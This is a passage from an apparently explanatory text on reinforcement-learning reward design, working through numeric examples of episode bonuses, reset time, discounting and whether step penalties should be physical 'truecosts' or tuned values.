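The same is true with discounting. If a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, *Maximizing the Rate of Return* shows that the value of the whole sequence is J/((1 − γ)D), where D is now the discounted duration. Adding c to each reward raises this value by c/(1 − γ) for every policy, as it does in any task that never ends.

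A bonus given once per episode behaves the opposite way. Without discounting, it can't change the agent's preferences in a single episode that is sure to finish, but when episodes repeat, it favours short ones because the agent collects it more often. If every episode gives an extra 6, quitting earns 6 per step, exit A 5 and exit B 2, so the agent does best by quitting over and over.

Time between episodes counts too. If a reset takes 10 steps, exit A earns 4/12, or about 0.33 per step, and exit B earns 6/16, or about 0.38, so exit B is now better. The two tie when a reset takes 6 steps. A constant stays harmless only if the agent also receives it during the reset.

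### One run or endless repetition

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, ask when the best policy for a single run is also best for endless repetition. In the single run, a robot in a deterministic world must reach a goal at the lowest total cost. In the repeated version, the robot receives a bonus and jumps back to the start each time it reaches the goal, and it tries to minimise its average cost per step.

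The two versions agree only if the bonus is neither too small nor too large. Suppose the lowest-cost route costs 10 and takes 10 steps, counting the jump back, while another route costs 12 but takes only 6 steps. The robot can also circle forever at a cost of 0.1 per step. With a bonus of B, the average cost per step is (10 − B)/10 for the lowest-cost route, (12 − B)/6 for the shorter one and 0.1 for circling. If B is below 9, the robot does best by circling and never reaching the goal. If B is above 15, it does best by taking the shorter route, because it collects the bonus more often. It chooses the route with the lowest cost for a single run only if B is between 9 and 15.

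If all routes to the goal have the same length, the size of the bonus can't affect the choice among them. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that when every episode lasts H steps, the best average reward is the best episode's value divided by H. The agent has to know which step it is on, so each state becomes H separate states.

### Real costs or tuned numbers?

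Georgiev and colleagues object to adjusting rewards until the robot does what its designer had in mind. They argue for a "truecost", which corresponds directly to something physical, such as time or energy, or to money. They would also end the task when the robot reaches the goal instead of discounting, since a discount factor usually has no physical meaning for a robot.

Their example is a row of positions numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step from position x carries a penalty of x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal has a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. A robot that pushes against the wall at 0 receives a penalty of 1 per step forever, which adds up to infinity without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the total penalty is only 10 for pushing against the wall and about 11.4 for walking to the goal, so the robot stays at 0. It walks to the goal only if the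 discount factor is above about 0.92.

One argument for tuning step penalties is that a designer often can't measure the full loss from taking a step. If the agent in the four-option task uses electricity worth 0.1 per step, a penalty of exactly that amount leads it to take exit B, with a return of 5.4 against 3.8 for exit A. This is the wrong choice when the task repeats, because each step also delays the next episode, and the reward lost to that delay is larger than the electricity cost. The designer can't measure the lost reward directly because it depends on the best policy, so they have to tune the penalty by trying a value, seeing what the agent earns and revising it.

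A tuned penalty often need not be exact. For example, any penalty between 0.5 and 4 per step leads the agent to exit A. For the maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, however long it takes, even a rough penalty per step reflects the designer's goal better than no penalty.

Georgiev and colleagues' objection is stronger when the task changes. If resets start to take 10 steps, exit B becomes the better choice and the right penalty falls to 0.375 per step. An agent that still receives the old penalty of 2 keeps taking exit A, and nobody will know to lower the penalty unless someone recorded why it was set to 2.
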